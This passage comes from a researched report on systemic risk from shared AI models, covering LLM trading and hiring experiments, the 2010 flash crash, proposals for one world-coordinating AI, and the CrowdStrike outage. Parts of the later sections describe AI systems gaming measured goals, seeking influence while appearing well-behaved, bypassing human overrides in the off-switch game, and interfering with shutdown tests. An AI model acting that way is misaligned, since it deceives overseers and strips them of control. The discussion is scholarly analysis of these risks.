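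In a third test, closer to credit assessment, Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. If the errors in ten firms' estimates of a bond's value were equally correlated, the typical error of their average would be 8.3% in the example above, much closer to the 10% for a single shared model than to the 3.2% for independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because any oddity in the researchers' ratings shows up as an error in both models. It may also be different for bonds.

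The researchers then simulated up to 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% received none. Some of these people were presumably a poor match for the job, so this figure overstates the harm. But two lenders' models could likewise make the same mistake about a person.

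A second LLM supplier can still keep a bank running when the first has an outage or stops selling its model. But a different method, such as a conventional statistical model or an analyst who reads the accounts, would be a better check on the model's judgement than a second LLM. The bank could also test both systems on a few thousand old loans with known outcomes and count how often they misjudge the same ones.

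### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Investors "herd" when they ignore their own information and copy others. Hansen and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System, repeated an experiment originally run on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four LLMs: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

Eight traders take turns. Each can buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100, or do nothing. Each trader sees a private signal, white for good news and blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the price and the earlier trades. In one version, the price fully reflects the information in earlier trades, so following one's own signal is always best. In the other, the price moves too slowly, so copying earlier traders can be profitable.

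| | Professionals | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal, first version | 46% | 61% |
| Followed their own signal, second version | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | About 20% | 0–9% |

Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. Their evidence that these models copied less than people did is good, but part of the reason was a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of decisions, the models valued the asset from their own signal alone, at 70 after good news and 30 after bad, and ignored what the earlier trades revealed. In one round, after four sales in a row, the price had dropped to 15.52. A model with bad news bought anyway, because 30 is more than 15.52. If the market's estimate was 15.52, the correct estimate after further bad news was

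100 × (0.3 × 0.155) ÷ (0.3 × 0.155 + 0.7 × 0.845) ≈ 7

so buying was a poor bet. In another round the price was 30, and every trader run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to trade on bad news, because 30 was also its own estimate. They weren't copying one another. They made the same error at the same moment, which in a real market could move prices just as herding does. Hansen and Lee did not set out to study this problem, and leave monoculture to other researchers.

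The researchers also switched the colours so that red signalled good news and green signalled bad news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then traded the wrong way in every decision, even though the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, was unaffected. If many firms had used the older model, they would all have made the same error and bought on bad news.

Firms may also teach their models to herd. In a further test, the researchers told the models when copying would be profitable. In the version with slow prices, copying would have been profitable in 82% of decisions, and the models copied in 47%. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency, so a trading firm would have an obvious reason to give such instructions.

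These four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes a larger gap in the evidence: no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents rely more on the crowd when markets are under stress, which is when herding would do the most damage.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that LLM traders have some of the biases that economists associate with bubbles among people. They also act on their beliefs more consistently than people do, so a mistaken forecast leads more directly to a mistaken trade. The paper found that changing the traders' instructions could make the simulated market more stable, and suggests that regulators could require such instructions as "cognitive guardrails". But if every firm had to use the same instructions, any flaw in them would affect every firm.

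### Can AI traders collude without agreeing to?

If traders with private information all trade on it heavily, the price soon reveals what they know and the profit disappears. Each earns more if they all hold back, but any one of them could do better still by trading heavily while the others wait. People might solve this problem by secretly agreeing to hold back, which is illegal.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading software could collude without an agreement. They simulated informed traders that used reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by profits and losses. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing. Prices then carried less information, and other investors found it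 harder to trade.

This happened in two ways. In the first, the programs learned to treat a large price move as a sign that somebody had traded too heavily, and responded by trading heavily themselves, which made cheating unprofitable. This works only if prices are not too noisy and do not react too strongly to the traders' information. In the second, which needs no threat of retaliation, a program tries a bold trade, happens to lose money, and wrongly learns that bold trades are unprofitable. If every program learns by the same method, they all become too cautious. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* calls this "artificial stupidity" and notes that it can persist even in efficient markets.

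Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because he takes it to mean a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was none. He has a point, and the distinction matters legally because a prosecutor would have no agreement to find. But other investors lose the same amount whatever people call it. The simulated programs were much simpler than today's LLM agents, so the study shows that such an outcome is possible, not that it is happening in real markets.

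### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. It is the most famous market failure involving automated trading, and it didn't require AI or a shared model. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two US regulators and analyses the trades.

At 14:32, when investors were already nervous, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. If trading doubled from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, for example, its sales target for the next minute would double from 4,500 to 9,000.

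Much of the high volume that afternoon came from fast trading firms selling to one another, so it didn't mean there were plenty of buyers, as high volume usually does. In about 14 seconds these firms traded 27,000 contracts and bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest firms traded in much the same way as on the previous three days. Those firms and the other short-term traders together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale.

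| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32:00 | The selling program starts |
| 14:45:28 | The program has sold about 35,000 contracts, and fewer than 1,050 buy orders remain, under 1% of the number that morning |
| 14:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically pauses trading |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini price stabilises |
| 15:08 | Most prices are back near their earlier levels |

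The pause lasted five seconds. The exchange's software triggered it after detecting that the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and move the price by more than six index points, or about 0.5%. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry any out. It then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning. By then there were more buyers and less pressure to sell.

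This was an automatic override. People had set the limit and the length of the pause beforehand, as engineers do with relays on the grid, so nobody had to make a decision in those five seconds. Pausing is easier for an exchange than for an electricity grid, which can't stop even for a moment without harm. The pause probably helped end the fall, though we can't know what would have happened without it.

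The five-second pause protected only the E-mini. Trading in individual shares continued, and buyers for some of them almost vanished. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 14:40. Nobody had stopped the selling program either, and it continued until 14:51.

In June 2010, US regulators approved pauses for individual shares as well. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). An official advisory committee later said the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, as FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports.

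A trading pause helps only if somebody uses it to reach a different conclusion. In May 2010, other investors saw that prices were too low and bought. If most firms had used the same model and it had recommended selling, they would still have wanted to sell five seconds or five minutes later. A longer pause would then have helped only if it gave people time to question the model.

### What central banks know so far

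The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, told the G20 governments in October 2025 that regulators were still at an early stage in tracking AI. Regulators had too little data on how much firms depend on outside suppliers and on whether AI makes markets move together, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The FSB (2025) suggests measuring how much a firm needs each supplier, how many firms rely on the same few, and how easily they could switch.

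In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 practices for firms that adopt AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) explains that the first four concern how a firm's leaders decide whether to use AI and on what scale, while the other eight cover its development and use. The practices are not binding. They apply to each firm separately, so fifty firms could follow all 12 and still depend on the same model.

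The Bank of England has begun to study the combined effect. In April 2026, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden told a parliamentary committee that the Bank was working with other countries to understand how AI agents might trade, and it planned to test them for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denied. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, also complained that the government had not yet used its powers over critical suppliers.

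By July the Bank was also worried about investment in AI companies. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) lists the threats in the Bank's latest stability report as a possible stock market bubble, greater exposure to cyberattacks, and AI companies' increasingly complex debts. These could cause a crisis even if no bank used AI to make decisions.

Adrian, at the IMF, asks supervisors to find out where firms use AI, which suppliers they depend on, and whether similar trading strategies could make different assets fall together. The IMF had said in 2024 that AI could improve risk management and make trading easier, or make markets harder to monitor and easier to manipulate, as CNBC Africa reported.

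Economists disagree about which effect will be stronger. Hansen and Lee expect less herding and possibly fewer bubbles. They also cite Danielsson and Uthemann, who argue that AI will probably make future crises more intense because it reacts to shocks quickly. Both could be right if markets are calmer in most years but collapse faster in a few. To find out, supervisors would have to know which firms use the same model for the same decisions, and most do not yet collect that information.

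## Proposals for one AI system that coordinates the world

Asteroid warning, weather forecasting, electricity and finance each have their own institutions and software. Several writers on advanced AI have considered putting such functions under a single system or authority that would make decisions for the whole world. No such system exists. If a crisis hit several functions today, conventional software would do most of the calculating within each, AI would supply some forecasts, and people would do nearly all the coordination between functions.

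### One asteroid and three decisions

Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid 60 metres wide with a 3% chance of hitting a coastal region of two million people in ten days. (Asteroid 2024 YR4 reached similar odds, but its possible impact was almost eight years away.) The figures below are hypothetical.

An impact would kill half the people who stayed, so the expected number of deaths without an evacuation is 0.03 × 1,000,000, or 30,000. An evacuation would cost $20 billion and kill about 200 people through road accidents and interrupted medical care. The civil authorities therefore want to evacuate. The grid company and the financial authorities also have to act, and what is sensible for one institution can cause trouble for the others:

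| Function | Sensible choice on its own | Effect on the other functions |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | Start moving people at once | Trains and electric cars need 500 MW more power, and the news sets off a wave of selling |
| Power | Shut down the region's plants early, so that losing them suddenly can't bring down the wider grid | Trains and traffic lights stop |
| Markets | Halt trading and payments until the danger has passed | Bus companies and families can't buy fuel |

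A system in charge of all three could keep the plants running until the trains had carried people out and halt share trading while leaving card payments open. It would also use a single estimate of the risk, whereas separate institutions might plan for different odds because some had older figures than others.

Faster planning would also leave more time for observations. The evacuation takes six days, so it must start by the end of the fourth day. If the institutions need two days to agree on a plan, they must commit after only two days of observations. A system that planned in minutes could use all four days of observations. If the observations on the third and fourth days would rule out an impact half the time, waiting would save $10 billion on average. People could get some of this benefit by agreeing on plans before any asteroid appears.

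A single system might also let rivals trust each other's promises. Suppose a neighbouring country could lend trains and 1,000 MW of power, but its government hesitates because new observations may move the danger zone across the border and it doubts it would get the trains back. Both governments would do better if both shared, but each is tempted to keep what it has. If one system ran both countries' trains and power lines, each government could trust the exchange because neither could cancel it. But then neither could override the exchange if it turned out to be a mistake.

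### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the most general form of this idea a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

A singleton could be a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to resist, but it could also be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a moral code that everyone enforced. It wouldn't have to control people's lives, and it could contain many independent groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

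Any singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, which are costly even when they don't end in war. The two governments that can't trust each other with trains have a small version of this problem. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he doesn't claim it would be a good one. One of his reasons is that human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations.

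A system that coordinated evacuations, electricity and trading would not be a singleton as long as governments could leave it. But if they came to depend on it so heavily that none could leave, it would have much of a singleton's power even though nobody had chosen to create one.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom later gave a stronger argument for global authority. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass, and a few people would have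 destroyed cities.

The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, the world can't reliably solve coordination problems between states, and people have many different motives, including a few who would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

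Some dangers would require extremely effective policing within countries, others strong global governance, and some both. Policing alone can't solve a problem in which states have reasons to attack first. To show what intense policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. AI would flag suspicious behaviour, and human officers would decide what to do. He calculates that this system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

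Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and gives no overall verdict on surveillance or global governance. He says the hypothesis supports them roughly in proportion to its probability. He also warns that global governance could create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and points to the dangers of relying too much on governance.

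The asteroid scenario is a much weaker reason for a world authority. Nobody can cause an asteroid impact with household materials, and countries already share warnings voluntarily. Better coordination would save money and perhaps lives, but that doesn't justify powers that Bostrom considers only because civilisation might otherwise be ruined.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a temporary AI system that would prevent technological disasters while people worked out how to create far more intelligent AI safely. The system would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control large numbers of robots.

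Goertzel's argument has five premises. Halting technological progress is impractical. Progress lets people do more damage with less skill and money. People will become less able to monitor dangerous technology. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly more intelligent AI that was likely to turn out well. A permanent limit on new technology would be undesirable. He considers the first four likely but not certain, while the fifth is a value judgement.

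The builders would give the system fixed goals, including these:

- It must not change those goals or rapidly change its own intelligence.
- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It must help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.
- It must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.
- It must avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
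- It must be open to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

These goals leave people little power to override or replace the AI Nanny. People can tell it that it is wrong, but it decides whether they are right. After 200 years it hands control to another AI, not to people. If a country built a rival system as a fallback, the AI Nanny might treat this as a threat to its work and stop it.

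The rule about majorities isn't a dependable safeguard either. If 80% of people opposed evacuating a region over a 3% risk, the rule would stop the system from doing so, even though the evacuation would save about 29,800 lives on average. In other cases, the system might misjudge what people would oppose.

Goertzel admits that specifying the goals is a hard problem with no perfect solution, and that the system might misinterpret the instruction to be open to correction. He also accepts that installing the system would require either unusual cooperation among powerful governments or one party acting without anyone's permission. He argues that the project should be judged against the alternatives, not against perfect safety.

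Critics deny that an AI Nanny would be easier to build than a far more intelligent AI. According to *Nanny AI*, a short article on the proposal, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making one safe would require solving most or all of the same safety problems. They have a good point about the goals, because a system with worldwide power that misunderstands "help to end disease" is dangerous even if it never becomes more intelligent. The abstract of Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a version that would hold back vastly superhuman AI forever, without the reassurance of a time limit.

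### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues that people can have the benefits of highly capable AI without putting a single agent in charge. He describes "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a bounded task, including developing new services, and none needs goals for the world as a whole.

In the asteroid scenario, one service would calculate the orbit, another would plan the evacuation, and others would handle power and payments. A coordinating service would check the plans for conflicts, and independent systems would search for errors. Officials would then choose from several options. Drexler suggests presenting costs, benefits and risks separately when it is unclear how people would weigh them. The officials would see each plan's expected deaths, cost and blackout risk instead of one overall score.

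Drexler expects people to hand over fast tactical actions, such as steering a defensive missile, because delay can mean defeat. He sees much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and choosing between them need not take long. People can also approve fast responses in advance. For example, officials could agree on day one that the power plants will shut down automatically on day nine if the chance of impact has passed 50% by then.

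This arrangement keeps decisions such as the evacuation at the "recommends" degree of delegation, but whoever designs the menu of options can still influence the choice by leaving something out. Drexler acknowledges that competition may favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good. He also warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and that several services might together behave like an agent that nobody intended to create.

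Today one general-purpose model can support many services. If the same frontier model plans the evacuation and reviews the plan, the review is as weak a check as it is among banks that share a model. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* extends the services approach to large language models, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* sums up its central idea as "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." The services approach may be a sound way to organise AI, but institutions would still have to pay for models that fail in different ways.

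Bounded services also don't solve the problem of the borrowed trains, because either government could still withdraw at the last moment. A treaty with deposits or penalties could make withdrawing less tempting, but some uncertainty will remain as long as governments can change their minds.

### Knowledge that no central system has

A central system also needs information that may not exist in one place. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, and only the people there have it. Prices let others act on that knowledge without learning the details. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers everywhere use less without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

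During the evacuation, a bus company knows which drivers will turn up and a farmer knows which bridge is too weak for lorries. A family may not know until it has to decide whether it will leave without its grandmother. People may also mislead the system. If every town expects the system to cut its request for buses by a third, each will ask for 50% more than it needs.

Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, replied in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that a computer could solve the equations of a planned economy almost at once, whereas a market finds its answer slowly by trial and error. Modern AI strengthens this reply, because much knowledge that was local in 1945 is now available to a central computer within seconds. Phones can show where the buses are, cameras can count the cars on a road, and a language model can read a million messages from residents.

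But faster computing doesn't make the towns' requests honest, and it can't collect a decision the family hasn't made yet. Hayek's objection is therefore weak against a central orbit calculation, which depends on measurements of the sky, but much stronger against central decisions about who gets fuel. In an emergency, though, selling the last train seats at market prices may give them to the richest people instead of those in most danger. A central system could set the evacuation deadline and reserve seats for hospital patients, while leaving bus companies and families to settle the details.

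### Abuse and permanent errors

A system with the powers needed for a good evacuation can empty a city, cut its power and stop its payments, and a dictator could use them against a city full of protesters. The system's operators could also profit by trading on an evacuation order before announcing it. Neither abuse requires any fault in the AI, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the concentration of power among the risks that can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

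Errors could also last longer under a single authority. Bostrom points out that when one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, others may overtake it, people can leave, and foreign ideas can reach those who stay. Flourishing neighbours also show that something better is possible. A bad singleton would have no such neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce this danger by maintaining different kinds of society within it.

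Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long term of office. If q is the chance each year of an error that nobody can reverse, the chance of at least one in 200 years is

1 − (1 − q)²⁰⁰

This is 18% if q is 0.1%, and 87% if q is 1%. Goertzel could reply that a world without an AI Nanny also faces risks every year. At 0.5% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 200 years would be 63%. The argument therefore depends on which yearly risk is smaller, and nobody can reliably measure either one beforehand. An arrangement that people can leave after five years has a large advantage, because they can learn from those years before deciding whether to stay.

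### Losing control without a revolt

The objections so far concern somebody seizing a system or a system doing the wrong thing. People could also lose control gradually while every system does roughly what its users ask. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as a lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way to regain it. People disempowered in this way might still be alive and even prosperous.

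Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe one route, which they call enfeeblement. As problems become faster and more complicated, people hand more tasks to AI for convenience. The AI systems then make the world faster and more complicated, so the only practical response is to rely on them more. People have little reason to learn the skills needed to take the work back. In the asteroid scenario, an emergency office might dismiss its planners after the system had handled five alerts well, and would then have nobody able to judge the plan for the sixth.

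People have given up many skills without losing control of their societies. Most people can't grow their own food, for instance, but some still can. Enfeeblement is more serious when almost nobody retains the skill. The best measurements of skill loss come from studies of pilots and doctors.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described another route in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at achieving goals that people can measure, but what people want is often hard to measure. Suppose officials judge the evacuation system by how many people register as having left. It could improve its score by making registration easier, even if many people registered and then went home. Officials would notice this the first time and correct the measure, but Christiano worries that as systems become better at satisfying every measure, people will gradually lose the ability to tell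 whether a good score reflects a good result.

He also described a more sudden failure. Some systems might learn to seek influence because it helped them succeed in training, and behave well as long as that served them. A war or natural disaster could then disrupt many systems at once, causing a common-mode failure across many global functions, and people might be unable to recover because so much of society ran on these systems.

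The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2019 that people have long employed agents who know more than they do, such as lawyers and managers. Economists have studied how such agents take advantage of their employers, and he saw nothing in this research to suggest that the losses become catastrophic as agents get smarter. The comparison is useful, but an employer can usually ask another lawyer for a second opinion. That protection is much weaker if the only competent advisers are AI systems with the same fault.

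*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the economy, culture and the state rather than on individual AI systems. These social systems serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit sums up the argument by saying that once human thinking is no longer useful to these social systems, we should expect them to serve human interests less well. This can happen without any AI seeking power. A government that got most of its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and one with automated police would have less reason to fear them. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, for example if companies use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect workers.

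*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. Its author has not heard of a version that doesn't depend on AI systems having the wrong goals, leaves all humans without power rather than concentrating it in a few, and is as plausible as a deliberate takeover by AI or by people using it. If AI systems faithfully obey their owners, the owners remain in control. However, the author thinks one version is worth considering, in which systems have somewhat wrong goals but don't seek power, and compares it to Christiano's slower scenario.

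This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it is less reassuring for people who own no AI systems. A town that wants to reverse an evacuation order is in much the same position whether nobody can reverse it or only a distant company can. In both cases the remedy is for the town, or a government answerable to it, to keep some real power over the decision.

### The off-switch game

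An off switch gives people power over a system, but a system that pursues a goal may have a reason to stop them from using it, since it can't finish its task while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) models this problem with a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide. The robot wants what the person wants but, unlike the person, is unsure whether the action is good.

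Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it lets the person decide, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, which is worth 0. The expected value rises to

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. It treats the person's decision to use the switch as evidence that the action is bad. More generally, if U is the uncertain value of the action,

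E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the possibilities. In words, a person who knows the true value and chooses correctly can never make the expected result worse.

The result depends on the robot being uncertain and the person choosing well. If the robot is sure that the action is good, it gains nothing by asking. If the person makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10e. This is 4 at an error rate of 20% and 2 at 40%, which is no better than acting at once. A robot that believes people's error rate is above 40% has a reason to bypass them, even if it shares their goals.

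Real AI systems may not have the goals or the uncertainty that the game assumes. In recent tests, some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, while many others complied.

### When switching off costs too much

In the original game, a person can switch the robot off for nothing. An institution that depends on a system can't, because switching it off also stops the function. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from *The Off-Switch Game*. Let c be the cost of switching off. People will use the switch on a bad action only if c is less than 10, because otherwise letting the action run does less damage. The expected value is

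V = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × min(c, 10)

Without a switch it would be 2, so the switch itself is worth V − 2:

| Cost of switching off | What people do about a bad action | Expected value | Value of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switch off and lose nothing | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | Switch off and lose 4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | Switch off and lose 8 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 12 | Let it run and lose 10 | 2 | 0 |

At a cost of 12, the switch still works, the system has not resisted, and the people in charge still know when the action is bad. But they depend on the system so much that stopping it would be worse than letting it continue, so the override is no longer useful to them.

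Suppose the evacuation system sends everyone to the port, and officials can see that the ships won't hold them all. They can shut the system off, but the railway has closed its control room, nobody has a current timetable, and the system also directs the ambulances. If they shut it off, people will be stranded across the whole region instead of only at the port.

A fallback makes the switch useful again by lowering c, the cost of switching off. If a staffed railway control room and a printed plan reduced c from 12 to 2, the expected value would rise from 2 to 5.2. The institution would then benefit overall as long as the fallback cost less than 3.2 per such decision.

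## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

In the evacuation example, officials could not safely switch off a system that so much else relied on. On Friday 19 July 2024, airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems of this kind when CrowdStrike, a US security company, sent a faulty file to computers running its Falcon program. The file crashed millions of Windows machines.

The outage came from a faulty file of detection rules that CrowdStrike's engineers had written, not from a decision by AI. Conventional software checked the file, sent it out and read it on customers' machines. Falcon does use AI models to recognise attacks, but CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes such rules as separate from the program's AI.

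### What Falcon does and where it runs

Falcon monitors a computer for signs of an attack. If the customer's settings allow it, the program blocks malicious software without human approval.

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies want this. Kernel software can see activity across the whole machine and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs. It is also harder to disable, even for an attacker with administrator rights. But an error in the kernel can stop the whole machine, whereas Windows can close a word processor that fails and keep running.

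### The missing 21st value

CrowdStrike releases new versions of Falcon, including its AI models, in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out rule files so that Falcon can respond quickly to new kinds of attack. Customers could not control when these files arrived, so on 19 July even those who had stayed on an older version could receive the faulty file. After the outage, CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) promised to give customers that control.

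The underlying error had been in Falcon since 28 February, when version 7.11 added a way to detect attacks that misuse one of the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. It led to the crash in five steps:

1. The definition of the new feature said that a rule could test 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20.
2. The first four rules accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon never tried to read it.
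3. On 19 July, engineers released two more rules, one of which required a particular 21st value.
4. A checking program compared the rules with the definition, which also said 21, and approved them.
5. On customers' machines, Falcon looked for a 21st value beyond the end of its list of 20. It found an invalid memory address there and tried to read from it, which made Windows crash.

CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but its 12 automated test cases also accepted anything as the 21st value. The rules it released in March and April did too, and because they worked, the company trusted later rules more. The error stayed hidden for 142 days. Loading the new file on one Windows computer before release would probably have exposed it, but at the time CrowdStrike did not test every new rule this way.

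### Why the machines could not repair themselves

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Withdrawing it protected machines that connected afterwards, but the crashed ones already had the file on their disks. When one of them restarted, Falcon loaded early and crashed it again, so it could not download a fix.

According to GeekWire, somebody had to start Windows on each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. Microsoft released a tool the next day that ran from a USB stick and sped up the work, according to SecurityWeek. Even so, a company with 10,000 crashed computers and 50 technicians would need 50 hours of continuous work if each repair took 15 minutes. CrowdStrike was able to override the release in a little over an hour, but it could not repair the crashed machines remotely.

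### How much damage the outage did

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated how many machines were affected. DW's *CrowdStrike outage* reported early flight cancellations counted by the aviation data company Cirium. Tully, Rao and colleagues looked for failures at US hospitals in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the cost to the 500 US companies with the highest revenue.

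| Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Windows machines affected | 8.5 million, under 1% of the total | Microsoft |
| Flights cancelled early in the outage | More than 5,000 of over 110,000 | Cirium |
| US hospitals with disruptions | 759 of 2,232 | Tully and colleagues |
| Large US health and banking companies with direct losses | About three-quarters | Parametrix |
| Direct losses of the Fortune 500, without Microsoft | $5.4 billion | Parametrix |

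The hospital researchers scanned hospital systems over the internet every two and a half to three hours and recorded which ones stopped responding, but did not ask hospitals what had happened. They examined 1,098 failed services and judged that 239 directly concerned patients, including access to medical records, scans and fetal monitoring. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" because nobody had checked whether the hospitals used Windows or Falcon, or whether their systems were really down.

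This is a fair objection to the count of 759, which may include some unrelated failures. But one of the two kinds of scan found 128 failures on 19 July, up from an average of six a day over the previous two weeks. Coincidence is a poor explanation for such a jump. The study does not show whether any patients were harmed.

The loss estimate is less certain. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, calculated it with its own model and published it five days after the crash. The estimate included all six airlines in the Fortune 500 as affected, although AirlineGeeks' *Thousands of Flights Cancelled Amid Global IT Outage* (2024) reported that Southwest was largely unaffected. Parametrix put the six airlines' total losses at about $860 million. Delta alone later expected $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra costs, according to Fortune (2024), so the average loss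 per airline is a poor guide to what any one of them lost.

Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion. CyberCube, another risk-modelling company, put the whole cyber insurance market's losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

### Why under 1% of machines mattered so much

Suppose 100 hospitals have 1,000 computers each, and 1% of all the computers fail. If the failures are spread evenly, each hospital loses ten computers and staff use others, but if they all occur in one hospital, it loses every computer.

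The CrowdStrike outage was closer to the second case. CrowdStrike had only 15% of its market in 2023, according to Gartner figures in Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). But Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) found that more than half of the Fortune 500 used it, and many customers ran critical services. An organisation that installs Falcon usually wants it on most of its computers, including spares. Delta told US lawmakers that the update hit more than half of its computers, including many workstations at every airport it served, according to Claims Journal's *Delta Rejects CrowdStrike Criticism, Sees $500M Hit From Cyber Outage* (2024).

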